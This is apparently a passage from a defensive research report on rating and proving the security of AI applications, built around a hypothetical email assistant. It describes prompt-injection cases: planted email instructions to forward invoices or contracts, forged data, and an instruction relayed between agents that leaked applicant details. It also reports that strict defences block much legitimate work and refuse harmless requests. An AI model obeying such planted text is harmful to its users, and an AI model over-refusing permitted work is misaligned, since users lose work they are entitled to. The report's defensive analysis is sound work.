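|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | Well, for a fixed version of the model and its defences |
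| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Only until an AI model can supply the skill |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Well, but it rewards secrecy |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited to moderate: 0 to 4 | Badly, because it has no entry for the number of emails |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer: 0 | Badly, because almost every attacker has one |

The total is 10 if the analyst considers the stranger's own account, where practice is unlimited, and 14 if the analyst considers the 30 days available to reach the victim. This one judgement determines whether the attack needs Enhanced-Basic or Moderate potential. If an AI model lets a layman do the same work in a day, the total drops to between 0 and 4, and the assistant gets no rating.

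The knowledge factor also applies to AI-enabled applications, but it rewards secrecy. If the attacker needs details of the filter that only a few of the vendor's employees know, the attack's score rises by 11 points, which puts it in the High band or beyond. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender shouldn't count on those points, because one leak would cancel them.

Rating the easiest attack also works well for AI applications. If the developer lets the assistant send files only to listed addresses, an attacker can no longer get the contract out by rewording an email. The easiest attack may then be to break into a listed supplier's mailbox. The evaluator would rate that attack instead, and the change in points would reflect what the restriction achieved.

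Measures of effort don't easily account for chance. The Common Criteria assume that an attacker who puts in the required effort succeeds, as a burglar does once the hole is big enough, but a language model may follow a planted instruction in one email and ignore the same instruction in the next. If each email has a 0.1% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the stranger would need about 693 independent attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, or 35 users at 20 emails per mailbox. Neither the 20 emails nor the month of preparation alone describes how well the assistant is protected.

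A curve can show both an attacker's effort and their chance of success. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose one for jailbreaks that plots the risk of success against the attacker's total computing operations. They object that success rates at a fixed number of queries ignore how much computation each attack uses, which can differ by orders of magnitude.

For the mail assistant, money would be a more useful measure of effort than computation, since it can also cover labour and accounts. One filter might let an attacker who spends €100 succeed 1% of the time and an attacker who spends €5,000 succeed 60% of the time, while for another filter the rates might be 10% and 20%. The first filter is better against casual criminals and the second against a determined thief. Each curve of success rate against spending would need a date, because an attacker with €5,000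 will probably be more capable next year.

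## Where can the strength of a defence be proved?

Researchers have proved the strength of some defences against small changes to images, leaks of training data, and actions that hostile text triggers in an AI agent. Each proof needs an exact threat model, and it covers every attack that fits that model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Unlike a rating in hours or euros, a proof doesn't go out of date when attackers get better tools.

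### A guaranteed distance for images

A classifier is *certifiably robust* at an image if someone can prove that no change up to a certain size alters its answer. Randomised smoothing provides such proofs for any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out its exact guarantee. The method has four steps:

1. Add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).
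2. Classify the noisy copy with the ordinary classifier.
3. Repeat many times and return the most common answer.
4. Estimate *pA*, the chance that a noisy copy gets that answer, and *pB*, the chance that it gets the runner-up.

The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than the radius *R*:

*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. For σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a change of 163 out of 255 brightness levels to one pixel, or of 16 levels to each of 100 pixels.

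The proof works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap, and the votes cannot change much, however clever the attacker is. In this example, a change of size 0.5 can reduce the top answer's share from 90% to 61% at worst, which is still a majority. At 0.64 the share can fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

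The guarantee depends on sampling, because nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a neural network. If all of 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *pA* is above 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 1.2 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the certified radius rises only to about 1.9. A larger guarantee therefore takes more computing for every image.

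The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside the chosen distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every change larger than *R*, some classifier with the same *pA* and *pB* would give a different answer. The barely visible one-pixel shift mentioned earlier is one such change. In a greyscale photograph 224 pixels high with one sharp vertical edge between black and white, it changes 224 pixels by the full range, a distance of about 15, which is more than 20 times the certified radius.

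A classifier's prediction can also be robust but wrong, so researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which they can prove the required radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also reports accuracy under a standard set of attacks, which can never be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, since some images may be safe even though nobody has proved it, and others may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody tried.

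In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2.0 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, it reports 44.3% at radius 0.75.

Other recent methods lead in their own comparisons, so there is no single ranking. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beats the earlier methods it is compared with on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, still do better but take 9 to 12 times as long. *LipNeXt* (2026) limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, and extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. With more training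 data and a still larger model, its ordinary accuracy rose but its certified accuracy fell.

After seven years of work, researchers still can't prove that a defence will withstand fairly small changes to most ImageNet photographs. These proofs don't apply to the mail assistant, because its attacker isn't limited to small changes.

### A limit on what training data reveals

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which compares training on two datasets that differ in a single record. For any set of possible results, the probability of getting one of them from the first dataset is at most *e*^ε times the probability from the second, plus δ. Epsilon (ε) is the main measure of protection, and lower values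 mean stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure.

This translates directly into a limit on membership inference, or working out whether a record was in the training data. Let the "results" be all the models that would make the attacker answer yes:

true-positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Suppose δ is close to zero and the attacker wrongly flags 1% of the records that were not in the data. At ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most 2.7% of the records that were. At ε = 8, *e*^ε is about 2,981, so the formula allows a true-positive rate of up to 2,981%, which doesn't limit the attack. The formula still limits an attacker who must make very few mistakes. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, the attacker can identify at most 0.3% of the records that were in the data.

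Developers usually get this guarantee with a training method called DP-SGD. At each step, it calculates how each example in a random sample would change the model, caps each change at a fixed limit, averages the changes and adds noise. The cap keeps any single example from changing the model much, and the noise hides the change that remains.

The noise also hides useful information. Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of only 60% on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 1, compared with over 99% without privacy. Getting above 80% took an ε of about 8. Developers therefore had trouble getting both a meaningful guarantee and a fairly accurate model.

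Is the real leakage as bad as the formula allows? Researchers audit it by planting an unusual record, called a canary, and checking how well an attack can tell models trained with it from models trained without it. *UniAud* (2025) gives the conversion:

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

An attack that identifies 20% of members with a false positive rate of 1% shows that ε is at least 3.0, provided the tester has run enough trials to trust the two rates. A developer's claim that ε is 1 would then be false. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes audits that use this kind of comparison to detect violations.

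An audit's result depends on what the auditor can see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that the proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who has every intermediate version of the model. Auditors with strong powers, such as control over the changes a record causes during training, have measured leakage within about 30% of the proven limit. Modi and colleagues instead gave the auditor only the final model and let it plant an ordinary input, called a canary, in the training data. They trained 400 models for each audit, half of them with the canary. For a claimed ε of 10, six such audits measured an ε between 0.47 and 3.46.

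Treating 3.46 as the real figure would be risky because an audit gives only a lower limit, and Modi and colleagues note that earlier researchers got close to the proven limit even with access to only the final model. Modi and colleagues also tested a filter that drops unusual records during training, which brought most of their measurements down to about zero without changing the proven ε. They say they can't tell whether the filter greatly reduces leakage or existing audits are poor at testing it.

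Differential privacy would help if the vendor trained the mail assistant's model on customers' mail. But its guarantee covers one record at a time. If each email is a record and ten emails quote the same contract, the protection for that contract could weaken to roughly ten times the stated ε. Differential privacy also doesn't protect a contract in the user's file store, which the assistant reads after training.

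### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

Developers can prove properties of the ordinary software around a language model, but nobody can prove how the model itself will respond to a stranger's email. The aim, as stated in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), is to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger an action with harmful side effects once an agent has read it.

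CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this by dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to a colleague, Maria:

1. A *privileged* model reads the request, but no mail, and writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the summary to Maria.
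2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the email in a variable. The privileged model never sees what is inside.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks this information against a policy.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices to an outside address, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write text. The program has no step that looks for invoices. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

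The policy check is necessary because a correct program can still act on bad data. If the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in the supplier's email, the attacker only has to change the address. A policy that lets the contract go only to people entitled to read it would block the message.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information-flow control, an older technique that labels data and restricts where it can go. FIDES labels each item as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted text is also untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract and Ben, Carla and Dan may read an email, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES then enforces rules such as "take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision" and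 "send data only to its permitted readers".

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planning model can read untrusted text when it needs to. Once it has done so, the software treats the model's decisions as untrusted and restricts its actions. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but it can't pass instructions to the planner through a yes or no.

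Costa and colleagues prove that their system can prevent confidential data from flowing directly to an outsider. The proof doesn't cover indirect clues. For example, if the assistant sends a particular reply only when the user's diary is full, an outsider who receives that reply can infer that the diary is full. Preventing all such clues would practically mean banning the assistant from taking any publicly visible action after it had read something confidential.

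### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, using GPT-4o. An agent without defences fell for 152 attacks. FIDES with its rules switched off fell for 21, and with the rules on it fell for none. The rules also stopped a lot of legitimate work, as these completion rates without attacks show:

| Tasks | Basic agent | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
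|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The designers intended some of the failures. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules exist to prevent. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or looked at untrusted data unnecessarily. A better model would avoid these mistakes, and OpenAI's later o1 model raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

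Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such tables compare unlike things. The basic agent's high score assumes that it may take any action it likes, whereas real products often ask the user first. They therefore counted approvals as well. Their own agent, Prudentia, adds two things to FIDES. It tells the planner what the rules are, and it lets the planner ask the user to vouch for an email once instead of approving each of ten actions that the email requests. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

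| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals used in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On this measure the restrictions hardly reduced the agent's usefulness, since Prudentia completed as many tasks alone as the basic agent did with a user approving every consequential step. A user who sees seven requests is also more likely to read them than one who sees 52. But whenever Prudentia asks for approval, security still depends on the user, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would recognise and reject an attack.

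*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent. That seems generous, given how far completion fell in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, where it reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write the whole program before seeing any data, and the data then made a step necessary that the program didn't include.

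AgentDojo may understate this problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that require more adjustment along the way, and GPT-4o completed far fewer of them with each of the tested defences than it did undefended. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) similarly criticises FIDES, arguing that an overly strict defence merely replaces unsafe actions with failed tasks. For an assistant that can send contracts, a failed task is usually better than an unsafe action, but users who find the assistant useless may switch the rules off.

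### Gaps between the proof and the product

A proof about a design applies to a product only if the software implements the design correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report Garby and colleagues' criticism that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to *no* and changes it to *yes* only if an email says so. If the email doesn't, the interpreter may label the *no* as trusted, even though the email's author decided it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of Python make it difficult to give strong guarantees about data flow.

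The policies can also be incomplete. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) studies attackers who forge data instead of planting instructions. A hostile email might contain text that looks like the start of a second email from the user's manager. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no policies, and 23.1% with its normal tracking and policies. A strict version that also tracked indirect influence stopped them all. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real applications than for a benchmark.

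CaMeL checks those policies one tool call at a time, so it is awkward to express a rule about the whole task, such as "the user must approve the contract before it goes out". Nikolaou and colleagues add software that checks the finished program, before it runs, for any path that breaks such a rule. If the software finds one, it has the privileged model rewrite the program. The check may also reject some safe programs.

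Connecting protected agents can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A planted instruction in the database passed through the first two steps as data. The coordinator then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

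The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, each tested on 949 cases, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with individually protected agents and 0.0% with the fix. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero even without CaMeL, so the 0.0% average is weak evidence by itself. The better reason for confidence is that, with the fix, no planning model ever receives the planted text.

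Hostile data can still influence which of a program's permitted steps an agent takes, which researchers call branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies it as a weakness of agents that operate a computer through the screen, where a fake button can lead the agent to take a dangerous but permitted branch. These agents need programs with many branches because they can't predict what a page will show. In tests reported in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), such attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5% against agents with separate privileged and quarantined models. Limiting in advance which destinations and values each branch could use reduced the success rate to zero, and the agents kept 97% of their normal usefulness.

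### The mail assistant under these rules

The stranger specified earlier wanted a confidential contract to reach an outside address. If the labels are right and the software enforces them, that attack fails whether the stranger sends 20 emails or 20 million. No success rate or estimate of effort could support such a claim. What remains open depends on what the user asks for:

| User's request | What the design guarantees | What a hostile email can still do |
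|---|---|---|
| "Send Maria a summary of today's mail" | One message goes out, to Maria | Make the summary false or empty |
| "If anyone asks to meet, add it to my calendar" | The only possible action is a calendar entry | Add a fake meeting |
| "Send the supplier the contract they ask for" | Only permitted readers of the contract receive it | Get the wrong contract sent, if the supplier may read that one too |
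| "Do whatever today's mail asks" | No consequential action without the user's approval | Persuade the user to approve it |

Developers must assign the labels carefully. A document that a stranger has put in a shared folder must count as untrusted, even though it sits among the user's own files. An email from a colleague's hijacked account would be labelled trusted if the developer trusted colleagues' mail. The rules also don't cover cases where the model misunderstands the user, though they would block some of the resulting mistakes, such as sending the contract to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

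False content is the hardest problem to remove. Suppose an email falsely claims that the supplier has changed its bank details, and the assistant repeats this in a summary. This breaks no rule, because the user asked for a summary and got one. When *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced the FIDES rules on AgentDojo, the attacks that still counted as successful concerned the agent's final written answer, which the rules did not check. Costa and colleagues mention a stricter rule that also requires the content of an outgoing message to be trusted. This would stop the assistant from sending the false bank details to Maria, but the user could still read them in the summary and pay the wrong account.

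## How do the strengths of several defences add up across a whole application?

Most applications have several defences, and their combined strength cannot be judged from their individual strengths alone. The mail assistant, for example, might have a filter on incoming mail, an approval button and a list of addresses it may send files to. Their combined strength depends on which routes to the attacker's goal each one blocks, and on whether they fail against the same attacks.

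### Drawing the routes

Analysts often draw these routes as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. The burglar needs only one of these. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, though, the burglar must both get the owner to say it and be listening.

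An analyst who has put a cost on each of the lowest steps can work out the cost of the whole attack by taking the cheapest of any alternatives and adding up steps that are all required. Strengthening one defence can therefore raise the cost of the attack no higher than that of the next-cheapest route. In Schneier's illustrative figures for opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably because threats would then be cheaper than bribery.

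Some attack steps have to happen in order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) defines a separate connector, called SAND, for these steps. In the paper's example, an attacker can take over a file server by first gaining an ordinary user's privileges and then exploiting a second flaw to gain full control. Another route uses two flaws in the login software, which the attacker can exploit in either order.

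*Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds the defender's actions to attack trees. A defence can attach to any step in the tree, and the attacker can then counter it. In the paper's data-centre example, strong passwords defeat attackers who try dictionary words, but lead employees to write their passwords on notes or reuse them elsewhere. A security guard makes a break-in harder, but also carries keys that a thief can steal. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) models each side as choosing a set of actions, and compares the results using a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every measure.

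A stranger who wants a contract from the mail assistant has at least three routes:

- **Email.** The message passes the filter, the model follows its instructions, and the user approves the reply.
- **Shared folder.** The stranger gets a document into the folder, the model follows its instructions, and the user approves the reply.
- **Stolen password.** The stranger logs in as the user and downloads the contract without involving the model.

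Suppose the filter lets through 10% of hostile emails, the model obeys 10% of those, and the user approves 10% of the resulting replies. A hostile email then succeeds 0.1% of the time, the rate assumed in earlier sections. A filter that lets through 5% would halve that rate but would not affect a planted document, which succeeds 1% of the time once it is in the folder. A list of permitted addresses applies to both routes because it acts after the model decides. Neither defence affects the stolen password.

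The model's tendency to follow planted instructions appears on two of the routes, as if it were two weaknesses. Kordy and colleagues have the same problem with two boxes labelled "Window", which could mean the same window. They use trees for simplicity and leave diagrams with shared steps to later research.

### A healthcare assistant scored with CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, put numbers on attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and coordinates outside tools such as translators. Each tree has one goal: to interfere with medical procedures, leak health records or disrupt access to them. The method has five rules:

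1. For each of the lowest steps, find a published vulnerability that resembles it and copy its CVSS exploitability, the part of the score that describes how easy an attack is.
2. For alternatives, take the highest value, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
3. For joint or ordered steps, take the lowest value, because the hardest step holds the attacker back.
4. Add the impact once, at the goal, so that the harm isn't counted again at every step.
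5. Represent a defence by changing the CVSS values of the step it protects.

Each path consists of preconditions, which are ways to gain a foothold, followed by an execution step. Prompt injection has five alternative preconditions, including a stolen login and a hijacked computer. The hijacked computer has the highest exploitability of the five, 3.89, and the injection itself has the same score. The path's exploitability is therefore 3.89, and adding an impact of 3.60 gives a score of 7.5, or High.

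Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored attacks on language models one at a time and could not find differences between them. Nagaraja and Bahsi expected whole paths to show differences, but 13 of the 15 branches across the three trees score exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose attacks that are easy to carry out over a network, assumed no defences, and gave each goal one High impact. They consider the change in a score after adding defences more important than the score itself. That is reasonable, but the initial scores are little help in deciding which branch to work on first.

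They compared sets of defences for two branches. One was prompt injection, and the other was orchestration errors, in which an attacker manipulates the software that assigns tasks to the model and tools. These are the path exploitability values, with the final scores in brackets:

| What the defender hardens | Prompt injection | Orchestration errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 (7.5) | 3.89 (7.5) |
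| The main preconditions | 2.84 (6.5) | 2.84 (6.5) |
| All preconditions | 1.62 (5.3) | 1.62 (5.3) |
| The execution step only | 2.22 (5.9) | 1.62 (5.3) |
| All preconditions and the execution step | 1.62 (5.3) | 1.62 (5.3) |

As with the safe, if only the easiest way in is protected, the attacker can use the next easiest. Protecting only the execution step works well in both cases, and for prompt injection it needs only fairly low-effort measures, such as cleaning up the input and marking which text is data.

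For prompt injection, the last row includes a clinician's approval of high-impact actions. This is the most expensive control in the set, but it doesn't improve on the score for hardening all the preconditions. Nagaraja and Bahsi think this finding helps organisations avoid paying twice for the same reduction, although they still see approval as a useful last resort.

However, the approval appears to add nothing only because the method takes the lowest exploitability on the path. This identifies the hardest step but doesn't measure the combined effect of several layers, so an attack with ten equally hard steps gets the same exploitability as an attack with one such step. If the clinician rejects nine out of ten of the attacks that reach the approval step, the approval prevents 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

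The values also come from flaws in other products, so the figure for a stolen login, for example, is weak evidence of how secure a particular hospital's login system is. Nagaraja and Bahsi did not attack a working assistant to see whether the paths with lower scores were harder to complete.

### Testing one of the rules

The way an attacker gets in can affect how hard the next step is. Nagaraja and Bahsi allow for this by giving the execution step the attack complexity that most of its preconditions have. If Low and High are tied, they use High.

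In their own example, an attacker has two alternative ways in, both with Low complexity. Their formula gives the execution step this exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

The defender then hardens one way in, which raises its complexity to High. The result is a tie, so the execution step also becomes High:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62

But the attacker can still use the other way in, which is unchanged. If its exploitability is at least 2.84, the exploitability value for the whole path falls from 2.84 to 1.62. With an impact of 3.60, the score drops from 6.5 to 5.3, even though the attack is as easy as before.

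Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule "conservative", but in risk assessment a conservative assumption errs towards overstating a danger, and this rule errs towards understating it.

The rule can also give a defender a better score for having more weaknesses. If an application has one easy way in and someone discovers a second, difficult one, the tie lowers the execution step from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker now has an extra option. This resembles hardness inversion, which Gilmer and colleagues described as a warning sign in tests where a stronger attacker does worse.

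A better rule would pair each way in with the execution step that follows it, score each pair, and take the highest score. In the example, the path would stay at 2.84 until the defender hardened both ways in. The published comparisons would not change, because wherever the majority rule made the execution step harder, the preconditions already had the lower value. But the flaw matters for anyone who applies the method to another system.

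Nagaraja and Bahsi leave the score unchanged for detection and response measures such as logging, alerts and regular replacement of keys, because these don't make a single successful attack harder. They acknowledge that these measures reduce risk in other ways, for example by shortening the time an intruder goes unnoticed.

This omission is serious for the mail assistant because the method would give no credit for spotting similar messages across many mailboxes, the defence suggested earlier against an attacker who targets many users. The problem comes from CVSS, not from the use of trees. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes attack countermeasure trees, which represent detection separately from mitigation and are well suited to calculating probabilities.

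### Why the miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Defence in depth means using several protections so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which safeguards that each fail 1% of the time all fail together only once in ten billion cases. This would take five safeguards whose failures were independent.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks beat both filters, 10% get through and the second filter is useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula that also covers the cases in between:

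share that beats both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures. For the two filters, the formula reduces to 1% + ρ × 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through. The second filter still stops almost half of what the first one misses, but the 5.5% is more than five times the 1% you get by multiplying the miss rates.

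*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failures in checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in text.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
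|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Combining different kinds of check therefore seems to help more than adding another model. The second row rests on only seven joint misses, and Yang cautions that the data don't establish independence. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they were not written for. Nobody adapted any of the actions to get past the checks, so the 1.3% is weak evidence of how the checks would perform against an attacker who has read the rules.

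*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing two judges with more accurate ones could therefore reduce their individual miss rates by more than it reduces the rate at which both fail.

Failures can also coincide because some attacks are harder to stop than others, whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a language model and found that differences in how hard the attacks were to stop explained much of why the safeguards failed together. No pair of safeguards failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same attack both succeeded without a safeguard. Two defences that fail on the same cases therefore don't necessarily work in the same way.

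A defence's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to other defences. In Yang's test, an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a person as missed. But when Yang combined the rule layer with any three judges, the combination missed the same actions with or without the extra rules, because the judges already caught whatever the extra rules would have added.

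The measured miss rate depends on how those referrals are counted. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if asking a person counted as stopping them, and 9.8% if it did not. The same question applies to the mail assistant's approval button, because a filter that passes doubtful cases to the user stops none of them if the user approves messages without reading them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also separate three questions that a developer could easily confuse. Can attackers get the same harmful result past each defence by tailoring the attack to it? Does a single message beat several defences? How often does an attacker beat the complete application? A message reworded to pass one filter may be more likely to trigger the next, so two defences that are each easy to beat could be hard to beat together. A defence may also alter the text that later ones receive.

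In their tests, attacks on the assembled safeguards succeeded more often than estimates built from separate measurements predicted, wherever the data were precise enough to show a difference. The estimates were also too low for false alarms, with a predicted refusal rate of 60% for harmless requests and a measured rate of 83%. False alarms accumulate because any one layer can raise them. If two filters each block 5% of genuine mail independently, together they block 9.75%, or 1,950 of the 20,000 genuine emails in the earlier example.

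The mail assistant's developer can avoid some of these errors by testing each layer on what the previous ones let through. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 hostile emails pass the filter. Many of these will look like routine business requests, and such emails may also be the most likely to persuade the model and the user. If the model obeys 300 and the user approves 60 of the resulting replies, the attack success rate is 0.6%. If the developer had instead tested each layer separately on all hostile emails and found a 10% failure rate each time, multiplying the three rates would have given an estimate of 0.1%. An attacker who can practise against the whole assistant may succeed more than 0.6% of the time.

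### Where the probabilities come from

Several methods go further and estimate the risk to a whole system. Their results depend on the numbers that analysts put in.

An attack graph shows how an intruder could move between the parts of a system. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, a program that generates such graphs from information about installed software, file permissions and network connections. The original program treats all files alike, whereas the extended version accounts for how an intruder who changes a model's training data can influence decisions far beyond the computer that stores the data.

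The routes in these graphs therefore come from facts about the system, but the severity scores come from security experts' rankings of the attributes of different attacks. A severity score doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed, so it can't be checked directly against later incidents.

FAIR, or Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a general method that divides risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. Analysts can enter a range for each factor and simulate a year's losses, much as ThreatFinderAI does, but they still have to find the estimates themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites an extension of FAIR that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on other events. The network can represent correlated failures if analysts know how strong the dependence is.

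*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The models cover attacks by criminals and states that use AI, not attacks on AI-enabled applications, but the same calculation could apply to both. The calculation is the expected-harm formula from the first section, with the number of attempts split into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker.

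An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the previous step succeeded. Murray and colleagues decided against using attack trees because a single network can't represent the variety of real networks, data on specific set-ups are scarce, and experts might have to supply an impossible number of estimates.

Even the simpler models required a lot of judgement. The researchers estimated the risk without AI from incident data, case studies and a review of each model by one expert. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine experts then estimated how much AI would help attackers, each making up to 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

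In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The results for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk, although even agreement with nine experts wouldn't show that an estimate was right.

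The experts also had to judge how an AI model's success on hacking exercises would change the number, success and cost of real attacks, and no objective data exist on this. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and say readers should not treat them as forecasts or use the exact numbers for decisions. They did not compare the estimates with later losses. Their "state of the art" is from October 2025, over a year before AISI reported that models had broken into its hardest simulated network.

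The published models don't include new defences that organisations might adopt in response to AI, so they can't show how much risk such a defence would remove. Murray and colleagues say the models could be extended to do this, and have published their numbers so that experts can identify exactly where they disagree, which is harder with a label such as "high risk".

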